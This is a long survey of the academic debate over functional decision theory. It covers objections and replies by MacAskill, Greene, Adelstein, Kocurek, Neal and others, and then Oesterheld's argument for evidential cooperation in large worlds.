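In another version of the argument, the lesion affects the money only through someone who examines the agent for it and fills the box if it will make her one-box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, merely because another agent is now involved. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as omnizoid, revived this argument in 2023 in a debate with Heighn, a LessWrong user who defends FDT. Heighn answered that FDT still recommends two-boxing, because the forecast depends on the lesion, which does not depend on the agent's decision. Adelstein's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* objected that the examiner looks at the agent's brain to predict what it will output, exactly as in Newcomb's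 problem. Heighn seems right about the case MacAskill described, in which the examiner looks only for the lesion. Adelstein's examiner, who studies how the brain will decide, is closer to an ordinary predictor.

MacAskill's most fundamental objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that whether they run the same algorithm depends entirely on how people interpret the display. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation,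 and so does FDT's advice.

Most philosophical theories of when a physical system carries out a computation imply that a single system carries out many computations at once. MacAskill points out that one of the computations carried out by something in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of boxes.

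Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule this out, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are running. People who believe minds are computations therefore have the same problem, though his reply does not help defend FDT to anyone who doubts that belief.

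Another commenter thought the calculators were a poor example, since they match perfectly once someone translates the signs. If the agent's output is "two-box" and the simulation's is "deux boîtes", she can easily match her outputs to the simulation's. This is a good answer for the calculators, but it doesn't explain how closely two systems must match when no translation is perfect, as with the ten voters in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

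### Which theory gets more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill found at least half a dozen versions of this claim in their paper. Sometimes Yudkowsky and Soares compare the lives of people who follow different theories, and sometimes they compare the average results of facing one problem many times. At other times they count what happens in situations the agent is not in.

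MacAskill thinks FDT's proponents confuse two questions that moral philosophers usually separate. One is which acts are right, and the other is which character, rules or methods of deciding it would be best to have. In chess, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. CDT and EDT are meant as standards for acts. MacAskill argues that if FDT is meant as the best method for an agent to use, it is not their rival.

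He also doubts that FDT would be the best method. Nobody has time for its calculations, so people do better with rules of thumb. And if society burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be safer. Yudkowsky and Soares had said people would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replied that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A commenter objected that the theory she followed could not affect whether she had the gene. The objection seems right. Learning that she followed EDT might be good news, but only in the way that abstaining is good news in the Smoking Lesion.

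Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, had already offered the kind of argument that MacAskill found missing from the FDT paper. Greene treats decision theory as a series of imaginary experiments. A pharmacist who tests a drug varies the treatment and holds everything else constant. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could vary either the agent's *act* or her *decision theory*:

- If the act varies and the forecast stays fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.
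- If the theory varies, the forecast varies with it, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million.

Both results are about causes and effects, so Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are running different experiments and need not disagree about how to calculate expected utility.

This is much the same diagnosis as MacAskill's, but Greene draws the opposite conclusion. Poor abilities, false beliefs or bad luck can stop a person from getting what she wants, and Greene finds it odd to count her rationality as a further handicap. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should be those who tend to do best. Greene therefore favours testing theories.

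Greene also specifies which tests are relevant. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, which addresses MacAskill's point about rules of thumb. The rewards must not depend on which theory an agent holds, except through what it leads her to do. We learn nothing about CDT if a demon kills its followers, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment by poisoning everyone who takes it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor responds to the expected choice whatever theory produced it.

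Bomb passes as well, and if its predictor examined the agent after she adopted her theory, Greene's method favours a theory that recommends Left. But Greene says a theory can get credit only for what adopting it *causes*. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, her theory could not have affected it, and Greene would say the case tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT has no such restriction, so the success-first argument does not support everything FDT recommends, even though Greene mentions it as a promising theory of this kind.

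Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in what they call *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem she is facing. MacAskill objects that, by their own admission, they can't define this class precisely, and that they don't explain why performance on these problems should decide between theories.

Schwarz's examples show how hard it is to distinguish fair problems from unfair ones. Greene's test counts Newcomb's Revenge, in which two-boxers do better, as fair because the demon responds to a predicted choice and not to a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes it because the predicted choice belongs to a different problem. Heighn called Procreation unfair because the story specifies that the father follows FDT, so a daughter who follows FDT cannot do better than having the child. omnizoid answered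 that she could do better by following CDT, and Heighn replied that her choice in the story was whether to have children, not which theory to follow.

One could instead call Procreation unfair because the daughter's existence depends on what her father did, not on what she does. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent's payoff also depends on what someone else does. To count that problem as fair, Yudkowsky and Soares have to treat the copy's choice as part of the agent's own behaviour, which a causal decision theorist would refuse to do. The definition of fairness therefore depends on FDT's view of what an agent controls, so winning in fair problems cannot be an independent reason to accept that view.

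### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill likes that FDT's defenders focus on what sort of agent to be, but he thinks a *global* version of CDT can answer that question without FDT's difficulties. Global CDT evaluates everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its causal consequences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because others can often tell what she is like and will treat her accordingly. MacAskill would say similar things about blackmail and the hitchhiker.

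Demski replied that a global theory can evaluate, among other things, an algorithm's output for given inputs. In Bomb, the output "Left" has the best consequences, since it also affects what the predictor's simulation does. So global CDT seems to give the same answer as FDT. MacAskill could agree about the output and still say that the *act* of taking Left is wrong, but it is then unclear how the agent should act on the two verdicts.

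Demski also argued that CDT and EDT are unstable in a way that FDT is not. Their followers would often pick FDT if they could choose a procedure for dealing with future problems, while a follower of FDT would keep it. This counts in FDT's favour for someone designing a machine. MacAskill can accept it as a fact about which procedure to install, though he expects the best procedure for an AI system to be much messier than any of these theories.

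### The debate in 2026

In June 2026 Adelstein, the critic who mistakenly counted Levinstein among FDT's supporters, published a longer attack on the theory. He blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and had been arguing about FDT since 2023, when he used it as an example of Yudkowsky being confidently wrong, as he recalls in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*.

Adelstein repeated the objection from Bomb, but put more weight on the claim that FDT has no content. A predictor will rarely run exactly the agent's algorithm. FDT's recommendation then depends on whether the predictor's algorithm would have had a different output if hers had, and he thinks there is no fact about that. He considered an obvious repair, in which the agent imagines *learning* that her algorithm outputs "one-box" and asks how much money she would then expect. But learning that her algorithm outputs "smoke"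 would also make her expect to have the lesion, so under the repaired theory she should abstain from smoking. The theory would then be a form of EDT in which the agent chooses policies in advance.

One could then apply the repair only to other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. Adelstein answers with a case where an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Under the restricted theory, she should again abstain from smoking. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that does not reduce to correlation, and he sees no prospect of finding one. This is a better argument than his appeal to the near-unanimity of academic decision theorists, few of whom have published anything on FDT.

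A reply came within days, from someone who claimed to be, just barely, a published academic decision theorist. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) proposes a version of FDT that makes no attempt to define when two algorithms are the same. An agent following it proceeds like this:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and treats that as her default.
2. She looks for processes in the world whose outputs match her own once she translates the labels, as with MacAskill's calculators.
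3. For each match, she works out the best choice on the assumption that the other process will choose correspondingly, allowing for the probability that the match is not real.
4. She follows the best of these plans if it beats the default, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

She finds matches by ordinary methods. She can compare two programs' code, or feed both of them many inputs and try to make them disagree. She can also run randomised trials to find out whether a supposed predictor is responding to a gene. The match must also be one she can exploit. This excludes the US economy, because nobody has found a way to use a resemblance between it and a human brain.

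The proposal allows the sharp jumps MacAskill describes and adds more. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality. She usually does the same with a shrewd human judge of character, who can't read her closely enough to reward a subtle policy. If the predictor simulates her, she takes one box. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box inside it and both boxes outside.

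This rule is easier to use than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it does not fully answer Adelstein. Testing can show that two processes give matching outputs, but in the third step the agent must still suppose that one would have changed with the other. Randomised trials come closer, since an experimenter could teach half the participants to one-box and see whether the forecasts change. But that would measure a causal effect of people's dispositions, and a causal decision theorist can believe in such effects and still take both boxes.

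The same post compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist considers encrypting a company's data and demanding $100 to restore it, but loses money if the company refuses, so attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing will almost never be attacked. In the rare case where the extortionist misjudges the company, it loses its data, even though the policy usually works. Critics of FDT judge the decision in that rare case, while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and we can't tell which is correct from the meaning of "rational" alone.

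Game theory does not settle the dispute over Bomb either. Demski noted in 2019 that FDT's answer is what game theorists would call the optimal strategy for a single player, while CDT's answer comes from also requiring that the strategy be the best one from every later point in the game. Game theorists often impose that requirement because they doubt that a player will carry out a threat once doing so would only hurt her.

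In July 2026, another forum writer proposed no longer treating FDT as a theory of rational choice. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should commit in advance to refusing blackmail, if she can. The writer therefore suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People would still use decision theory to judge which acts are rational, but they would use "commitment theory" to decide when to bind themselves to do something else. In the writer's retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps and reaches for the safe box, but loyalty to her past self finally leads her to take the box with the bomb.

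This concedes MacAskill's claim that taking Left is not the rational act, while keeping most of FDT's practical advice. It may also describe what many people find attractive in FDT, though the writer thinks the LessWrong view is closer to the truth. But the writer is too quick to call the general commitment "tautologically good". Newcomb's Revenge shows that a disposition to one-box can cost money, so whether the commitment helps depends on which predictors a person is likely to meet. The commitment also cannot influence a forecast that someone has already made. The writer answers that nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter. In Bomb, however, a predictor has done so, and an agent who first makes the commitment after reading the note would burn to death without having improved her chances.

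## Alexander Kocurek on impossible suppositions, and other later responses by philosophers

Fiona, who follows FDT, compares her options by supposing that her decision function gives outputs it cannot give. Adelstein's complaint that FDT has no content is largely about this step, because nothing in the theory determines what else would be true if the function gave such an output.

Soares and Fallenstein think the difficulty is general, because each decision theory formalises reasoning about what would have happened, and nobody yet has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes a related argument, that any algorithm that finds the best action must work out what the other actions would have been worth. It ranks the theories by how much of the actual world they change to do so. EDT changes a lot, CDT as little as possible,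 and FDT falls in between. But the theories also differ in the kind of change they require. A follower of CDT imagines her hand reaching for the other box, which is mathematically possible, while Fiona, who follows FDT, imagines a function having a value that it cannot have.

### Three worries about supposing the impossible

In his referee report, Schwarz complained that the FDT paper said very little about how to do this, and gave three reasons to doubt that anyone could.

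He began with how mathematicians reason about false statements. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add one. None of those primes divides the result, so there would have to be another prime, which contradicts the supposition. Mathematicians accept that if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, even a contradiction, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona reasoned like this, she would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but also that it would contain $1,000,000 and that it would contain a round square. This example is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who had cited mathematicians' ease with false conjectures as a reason for optimism.

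The next worry is about the probabilities Fiona needs to calculate expected values. While she supposes that her function outputs "two-box", she is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she were unsure that 0 and 1 are different numbers. But elementary arithmetic may entail that her function does *not* output "two-box". She would then be certain of some premises and also certain that something they entail is false, which violates the laws of probability.

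Schwarz also asked what Fiona should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT's output is different. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, such as someone striking a match at noon. But FDT's output for a given input is not an event and has no time or place. Suppose that FDT in fact recommends paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker and refusing to pay a blackmailer. When Fiona supposes that it recommends paying the blackmailer, can she still assume that it recommends paying the driver? If not, she might base her decision about the blackmailer on what would then have happened to her in the desert.

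Schwarz also wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen an impossible supposition. Fiona could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation, which is possible, since some agents do. But they assume that she is certain she follows FDT, and hold this fixed whatever else she supposes. Schwarz guessed that they had a reason for this but could not find it in the paper.

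### What "my decision algorithm" refers to

Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, developed this suggestion in a short conference paper in 2024. He represents a decision algorithm as a function, δ, that takes a situation and an option and returns the option's expected value. EDT and CDT are both algorithms of this kind. In the notation he uses for those two theories, FDT becomes

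FDT(*a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ δ ranks *a* highest) × V(*a*, *s*)

The double bar again marks the probability that *s* would hold if the agent did *a* (for CDT) or if her algorithm ranked *a* highest (for FDT).

Whether this supposition is impossible depends on what "δ" refers to. There are eight planets and could have been seven, but the number eight could not have been seven. "Eight" is a *rigid designator*, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world, while "the number of planets" refers to different numbers in different worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares define a decision as the output of "a fixed mathematical function", so they use the name of Fiona's algorithm rigidly. Kocurek proposes reading "my decision algorithm" like "the number of planets", so that in each possible world it refers to whichever algorithm the agent uses there. Since Fiona might have used a different algorithm,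 her algorithm might have given a different recommendation, and the supposition is not impossible.

He argues that FDT's supporters still get the advice they want in Newcomb's problem, the Smoking Lesion and Death in Damascus. The agent's algorithm helps explain both her choice and the forecast, so if it had recommended two-boxing, the predictor would probably have noticed. The algorithm does not explain whether she was born with a lesion.

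The two readings give the same result only if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. She must be certain that if her algorithm recommended something else, it would still be the algorithm she uses now, and that if the algorithm she uses now recommended something else, she would still be using it. This is a strong assumption, because many philosophers think any possible world is closer to the real one than any impossible world is. An agent who satisfies the condition instead treats a world where mathematics is different as closer than one where she runs a different algorithm.

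Hardly anyone knows their own decision-making well enough to be so certain. Kocurek allows a few exceptions, such as someone who has been through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the assumption may be more reasonable for an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Even then the assumption seems optional, because an agent that knows what code it is running can still consider what would have happened if it had been running different code.

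Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected this solution because the predictor forecasts the function Fiona actually uses. Kocurek could answer that she should imagine having used the other function all along, so that the predictor could have found out.

That answer works for a predictor who examines the agent, but not for a copy that has no connection with her, and none of his three cases involves such a copy. If the calculator in Paris had been running something other than addition, it would have shown a different answer, but the one in Tokyo would have shown the same answer as before. Both would have changed only if the sum had come out differently. Similarly, if Fiona plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who arrived at her algorithm independently, imagining that she had a different algorithm gives her no reason to imagine that the other player did too. On Kocurek's reading, FDT would then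 recommend defecting. If the other player is a duplicate made from Fiona, however, a difference in Fiona before the copying would have carried over. Levinstein and Soares had allowed in 2020 that someone might reformulate FDT to avoid impossible suppositions. Kocurek's reading seems to avoid them, but also to give up much of the theory's case for cooperating with people who merely think alike.

### Keeping the probabilities coherent

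Since some agents may satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, Kocurek also defends the version of FDT that uses impossible suppositions. Philosophers already have several accounts of such suppositions. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and consider which impossible worlds are most like ours. Others put mathematical facts into causal diagrams, much as Yudkowsky did with the answer to his calculators' sum. Kocurek favours an approach he developed with Ethan Jerzak, which treats an impossible supposition as a change in what some of the words mean.

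He uses it to answer Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities. An agent who supposes that a statement A is both true and false gives "A and not A" a probability of 1, so she must also give A and "not A" a probability of 1 each. But the probabilities of A and "not A" should add up to 1.

According to Kocurek, this argument confuses two senses of "not": that of the theorist who states the laws of probability, and that of the agent whose beliefs the theorist is describing. These senses can differ for real people, such as intuitionists, who are logicians who do not accept that every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist may be less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not", while a theorist describing her beliefs still gives the classical version of that sentence a probability of 1. Similarly, Fiona can be certain of a contradiction in her own sense of "not" while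 the theorist's version of it has a probability of 0, so her probabilities obey the usual laws as the theorist states them.

This also suggests how an agent could work out what follows from an impossible supposition. To suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337, she can read "+" as an operation that gives that answer and ask what a calculator performing that operation would show. She no longer has to accept that everything follows, because the proofs of a contradiction rely on the usual meaning of "+".

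She still has to decide what to hold fixed. On one reading of "+", only this sum has a new answer, while on another, so does every sum of two numbers ending in 8. Kocurek says context determines which readings are reasonable, but concedes that in a sense the problem remains. He suggests that designers could let artificial agents learn which diagrams or rankings of worlds earn them the most in typical scenarios. What the agents learned would then depend on which scenarios the designers thought typical, and that choice can matter a lot, as it does in Newcomb's Revenge.

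Kocurek defends FDT against one of its main objections but does not accept the theory. He describes himself as a causal decision theorist, grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument, and leaves the counterexamples from Schwarz and MacAskill for another time. If he is right, critics can no longer dismiss FDT merely because it involves impossible suppositions, but they can still object to its advice.

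### Paying to get bad news more often

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue against EDT and compare it with a rival, FDT. David Lewis had complained in 1981 that EDT tells people to manage the news, that is, to choose an act because it would be good to learn that they had done it, even when the act does no good. He had in mind one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it, because FDT also recommends one-boxing, without telling people to manage the news.

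To explain why, they divide the facts an agent cares about into those her act can influence ("downstream") and the rest ("upstream"). EDT lets her choice of act change the probabilities she gives to upstream facts, whereas CDT keeps those probabilities the same for every act. FDT also keeps them the same, but it counts a fact as downstream if the output of her decision procedure influences it, causally or otherwise, so the forecast in Newcomb's problem is downstream. A causal decision theorist can still object that FDT gives bad advice or has bad metaphysics, but not that it recommends acts for their news value.

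Their own case against EDT is called Torture. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will release John, and if tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, John goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After heads, the light is red 10% of the time and green 90%, and after tails the reverse. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He has just seen a red light and does not know which round it is.

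| | Average number of red lights after heads | Average number of red lights after tails | Chance of torture, given a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 0.20 | 1.80 | 90% |
| John pays | 0.29 | 1.89 | 87% |

Paying produces extra red lights that don't indicate torture, so each red light becomes slightly weaker evidence of torture. EDT therefore recommends paying if John minds torture enough. But the kidnappers torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't. CDT and FDT both recommend that John keep his dollar, since neither his act nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin.

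Philosophers disagree about what someone in John's position learns from a red light. On one minority view, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and the chance of torture is 84% whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so John never has the same experience twice. The figures in the table are for that version.

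Torture improves on XOR Blackmail because it needs no uncanny predictor, but it shares one limitation. A follower of EDT who chose a policy before seeing any light would not pay, because her policy would tell her nothing about the coin. The paper uses FDT as an example of a theory that one-boxes for reasons unlike EDT's, but does not endorse it. Levinstein, who had co-written the main published defence of FDT three years earlier, refers here to "functional decision theorists" as if he were not one of them.

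### A version of Newcomb's problem that someone could stage

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends CDT against EDT and discusses FDT at the end as another rival. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people argue about predictors they cannot picture. He describes one that a rich and unscrupulous person could set up today.

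The predictor sorts people into categories and records how often earlier participants in each category took one box. The organisers have to lie to the earliest participants, who must believe that the predictions are already accurate. In one of his examples, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town and differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor, who might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, is right 80% of the time. A participant doesn't know which categories matter or how people in hers tend to choose. Her choice is therefore evidence of how people like her choose, and so of what is in the box. MacAskill's example of a predictor who goes by nationality lacked this feature.

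EDT recommends one-boxing here and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal argues that FDT has no good option. The predictor has no model of the participant's reasoning, so FDT should apparently recommend two-boxing. But one-boxers will leave with $800,000 on average and two-boxers with $201,000. FDT's followers would then do no better than CDT's, and would face the objection that they could have been richer. Alternatively, Fiona could imagine that the earlier participants would have chosen differently if her function had a different output, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

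FDT's defenders will probably choose two-boxing, as Levinstein and Soares did for a predictor who relies on eye colour. They can say that the one-boxers are richer because of the group they belong to, just as non-smokers are healthier in the Smoking Lesion. That seems reasonable, but it means giving up the general claim that FDT's followers end up with more.

In another version, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills the opaque box for all participants if most people in the population would one-box, and for none otherwise. Participants know only that one-boxers make up either 80% or 20% of the population. Someone who considers herself typical and initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely should become 80% confident that her box is full if she finds herself taking only that box. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, even though two-boxers always leave with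 exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal thinks a Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar people is like this, because neither player is responding to a forecast about the other in particular. Fiona would have a reason to one-box only if enough of the population shared her decision function to change which choice was more common. Whether enough people share it depends again on how alike two people must be for their choices to count as outputs of the same function.

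Neal believes that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. If the simulation would be conscious, the participant might be the simulation, as commenters on Schwarz's and MacAskill's posts had already suggested. Neal gives the two possibilities equal odds and assumes that the simulation would care about the real person. One-boxing then costs $1,000 if she is real and gains the real person $1,000,000 if she is not, so even under CDT its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing. FDT also recommends one-boxing, and Neal concludes that FDT is "superfluous" in such cases.

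Neal leaves open whether a forecast could be more exact than categories allow without anyone creating a conscious simulation. Computer programs may provide such cases. A predictor might prove what a program will output without running it, much as the young Gauss found a sum without adding each number in turn, so there would be no simulation for the program to mistake itself for. Neal briefly considers programs as participants but sets them aside because he takes Newcomb's problem to be about how human beings should choose. So although he and Kocurek both reject FDT, they leave the most room for it with machines, which is what MIRI wanted it for.

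*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), by Sjölander of the Karolinska Institutet, mentions FDT only in passing. Sjölander includes each agent's decision theory as a variable in a causal model, and says in a footnote that Levinstein and Soares had used something similar. He also criticizes them for declaring EDT right and CDT wrong about certain cases without defining what it means for a theory to do well.

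Sjölander's own test is how well people would fare on average if a policymaker got everyone to follow a particular theory. Suppose that switching everyone from a one-boxing theory to a two-boxing theory raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ. With the usual prizes, people gain on average from the switch only if Δ is less than 0.1%. Sjölander doesn't apply this result to FDT, but it should hold there too, because he assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone. Like Greene's tests, his concerns the effects of adopting a theory. It therefore requires no impossible suppositions, but it leaves open which act is rational once the predictor has made the forecast.

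### Whether any academic decision theorist accepts FDT

Adelstein treated the near-unanimous rejection of FDT by academic decision theorists as a point against it. The evidence for the stronger claim that none of them accepts it is only indirect. Schwarz remarked in 2018 that the theory had made little headway among philosophers, but this was a well-informed impression rather than a count. He, MacAskill and Kocurek have all examined FDT closely and rejected it. The PhilPapers survey asked whether respondents would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but not which decision theory they accepted, and some of the few specialists who favoured one box were presumably followers of EDT. This suggests that FDT has few supporters among specialists, but cannot show that it has none.

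Whether there are exceptions also depends on who counts as an academic. Soares qualifies if publishing on decision theory in a leading philosophy journal is enough, although he works at MIRI and not at a university. If a university post is required, the obvious candidate is Levinstein, who seems to support FDT only some of the time. The writer who proposed a "pragmatic" FDT in 2026 also claimed to be a published academic decision theorist, though only barely.

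What counts as accepting the theory is equally unclear. Greene called FDT promising, which falls short of endorsing it. Spohn, Meacham and Fisher each defend some of the same advice on other grounds. Several philosophers with good academic credentials are willing to one-box for reasons other than EDT's. Far fewer people have argued in print for FDT itself, including its impossible suppositions, and most of them come from MIRI.

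## Evidential cooperation in large worlds: from Oesterheld's argument to doubts about its use

Academic philosophers mostly asked whether FDT is true, while researchers at CLR were more interested in what follows if it is rational to cooperate with agents who think alike, whichever theory explains why. Caspar Oesterheld gave the fullest answer in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which CLR's predecessor published. He argued that people should give weight to the values of beings in parts of the universe they can never reach, because doing so is evidence that some of those beings will do likewise. He called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

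### Hofstadter's letter

Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" in a 1983 article for *Scientific American*. The "super" means inclusive, as in "superorganism". In a simplified version of his game, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Each C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen people, and each D gives $5 to its sender. Everyone cares only about their own money.

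Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But if all twenty send D, they get $5 each, and if all twenty send C, they get $38 each. The players also learn from the letter that they were chosen because they are all rational. Hofstadter thought this settled that a player should send C. If there is a single rational answer, the others will reach whatever answer she reaches by reasoning, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 all get the same result.

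Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, which doesn't require the players to be perfectly rational or perfectly alike. Suppose that sending C makes each of the other players more likely to send C by Δ. A player who sends C gives up $5 and can expect an extra $38 × Δ from the others, so C pays if Δ is more than about 13%.

Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and the cooperators he quoted had reasons other than superrationality. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth anyway, because people usually have much better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. So he turned to distant agents, about whom nobody has such evidence.

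### From the letter to the multiverse

His argument has five premises:

1. The universe contains an enormous number of agents, most of whom can never affect one another.
2. Some of them think about problems like Hofstadter's in much the same way as we do.
3. Our choices are therefore evidence about theirs.
4. Many of these agents have values that differ from ours.
5. Agents can sometimes do a lot for others' values at little cost to their own.

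If all five are true, we are in the position of Hofstadter's players, and should help other agents' values whenever we would give up little enough by doing so.

For the first premise, Oesterheld uses "multiverse" loosely for any physical theory that implies enough agents. One such theory is that space is infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model in cosmology. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also qualifies, though informal polls put its support among physicists between 10% and 50%. Oesterheld adds that someone who is unsure should still act as if the universe is large, because her choices matter more if it is. This argument doesn't work for people who care about average welfare, since they would have more influence in a small universe.

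The second and third premises don't require close copies of us. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all. If that leaves a billion who are, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. He denies that this is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else. He compares the situation to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue ones. The comparison depends on that independence. If there is a small chance that our choices are linked to everyone's and a large chance that they are linked to nobody's, ECL does rely on a small chance of a vast reward.

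Oesterheld thinks that one agent's cooperation rarely makes others less likely to cooperate. Someone who learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise her estimate of how many others do. There is also a mathematical limit on how much the members of a group can disagree. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always do the same thing.

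The fourth premise matters because agents who share all their values have nothing to trade. Oesterheld defends it by pointing out that decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. If Hofstadter's players were sadists and he rewarded them with hours of torturing people, they too would get more of what they want by cooperating. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, both think that non-causal considerations matter to decisions, yet they have very different values. These examples show that agents can reason alike while wanting different things, but they don't show that our choices correlate as strongly with the choices of agents whose values differ from ours as with those of agents who share our values.

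To illustrate the fifth premise, Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about suffering and lives where hardly any remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Elsewhere, a lover of art has all the art she could want and is surrounded by misery she could easily relieve. If each does what the other would want, both end up, without ever finding out, far better off by their own standards.

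This can only work with agents who care what happens in places they will never see. It also requires some idea of what they value, and Oesterheld claims only weak evidence about that, mostly from biological and cultural evolution. He recommends fairly general measures, such as encouraging cooperation and moral reflection on Earth and making sure future AI systems reason well about decision theory, since they could work out the details better than we can.

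### Helping those who cannot help back

The agents we help don't have to be able to help us. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who don't know their places in it. Each can give $5 to the next person or keep $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who gave to her, but a player who gives can expect that the player before her probably gave too, since they face the same choice. Giving is therefore worth about $5 to her, compared with $2 for keeping.

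If the players know their positions in the order, cooperation may collapse. The first player has nobody before her, so she keeps the $2. The second can predict this and keeps her $2 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later player.

However, an agent can leave out anyone who doesn't cooperate on these grounds, because acting for a particular reason gives her no evidence about agents who don't recognise that reason. She also gains nothing by pretending to help, though she might in ordinary cooperation, because the benefit comes from what her choice indicates about other agents rather than from how they react to it.

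### What the argument takes from MIRI's theories

Oesterheld tries to stay neutral between decision theories. He lists TDT, UDT and FDT as alternatives to CDT, along with EDT and theories by Spohn and others, and holds that superrationality works in most of them. The full title of his *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* gives the alternatives as "FDT/UDT/EDT/...".

EDT is enough for the central step in the argument for ECL. An agent who follows EDT only has to believe that distant agents are more likely to compromise if she does. The correlation can be weak, and she doesn't have to know its source. FDT supports the same step if the distant agents' choices depend on the same function as hers. This is clearest for exact copies, but they share her values and so have nothing to trade with her. ECL needs agents who reason like her but have different values, and FDT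 has no settled account of whether their choices would change with hers. FDT may well support ECL, but the argument is easier to make with EDT.

Yudkowsky's paper on TDT plays a smaller part. Oesterheld takes the chewing-gum case from it to discuss the objection that anyone who reasons from correlations must refuse the gum. He replies that the correlation there comes from a gene, whereas similar reasoners are correlated because the same logic leads them to the same answer. TDT makes this distinction, but so does Spohn's version of CDT. Oesterheld also gives the tickle defence, which requires only EDT.

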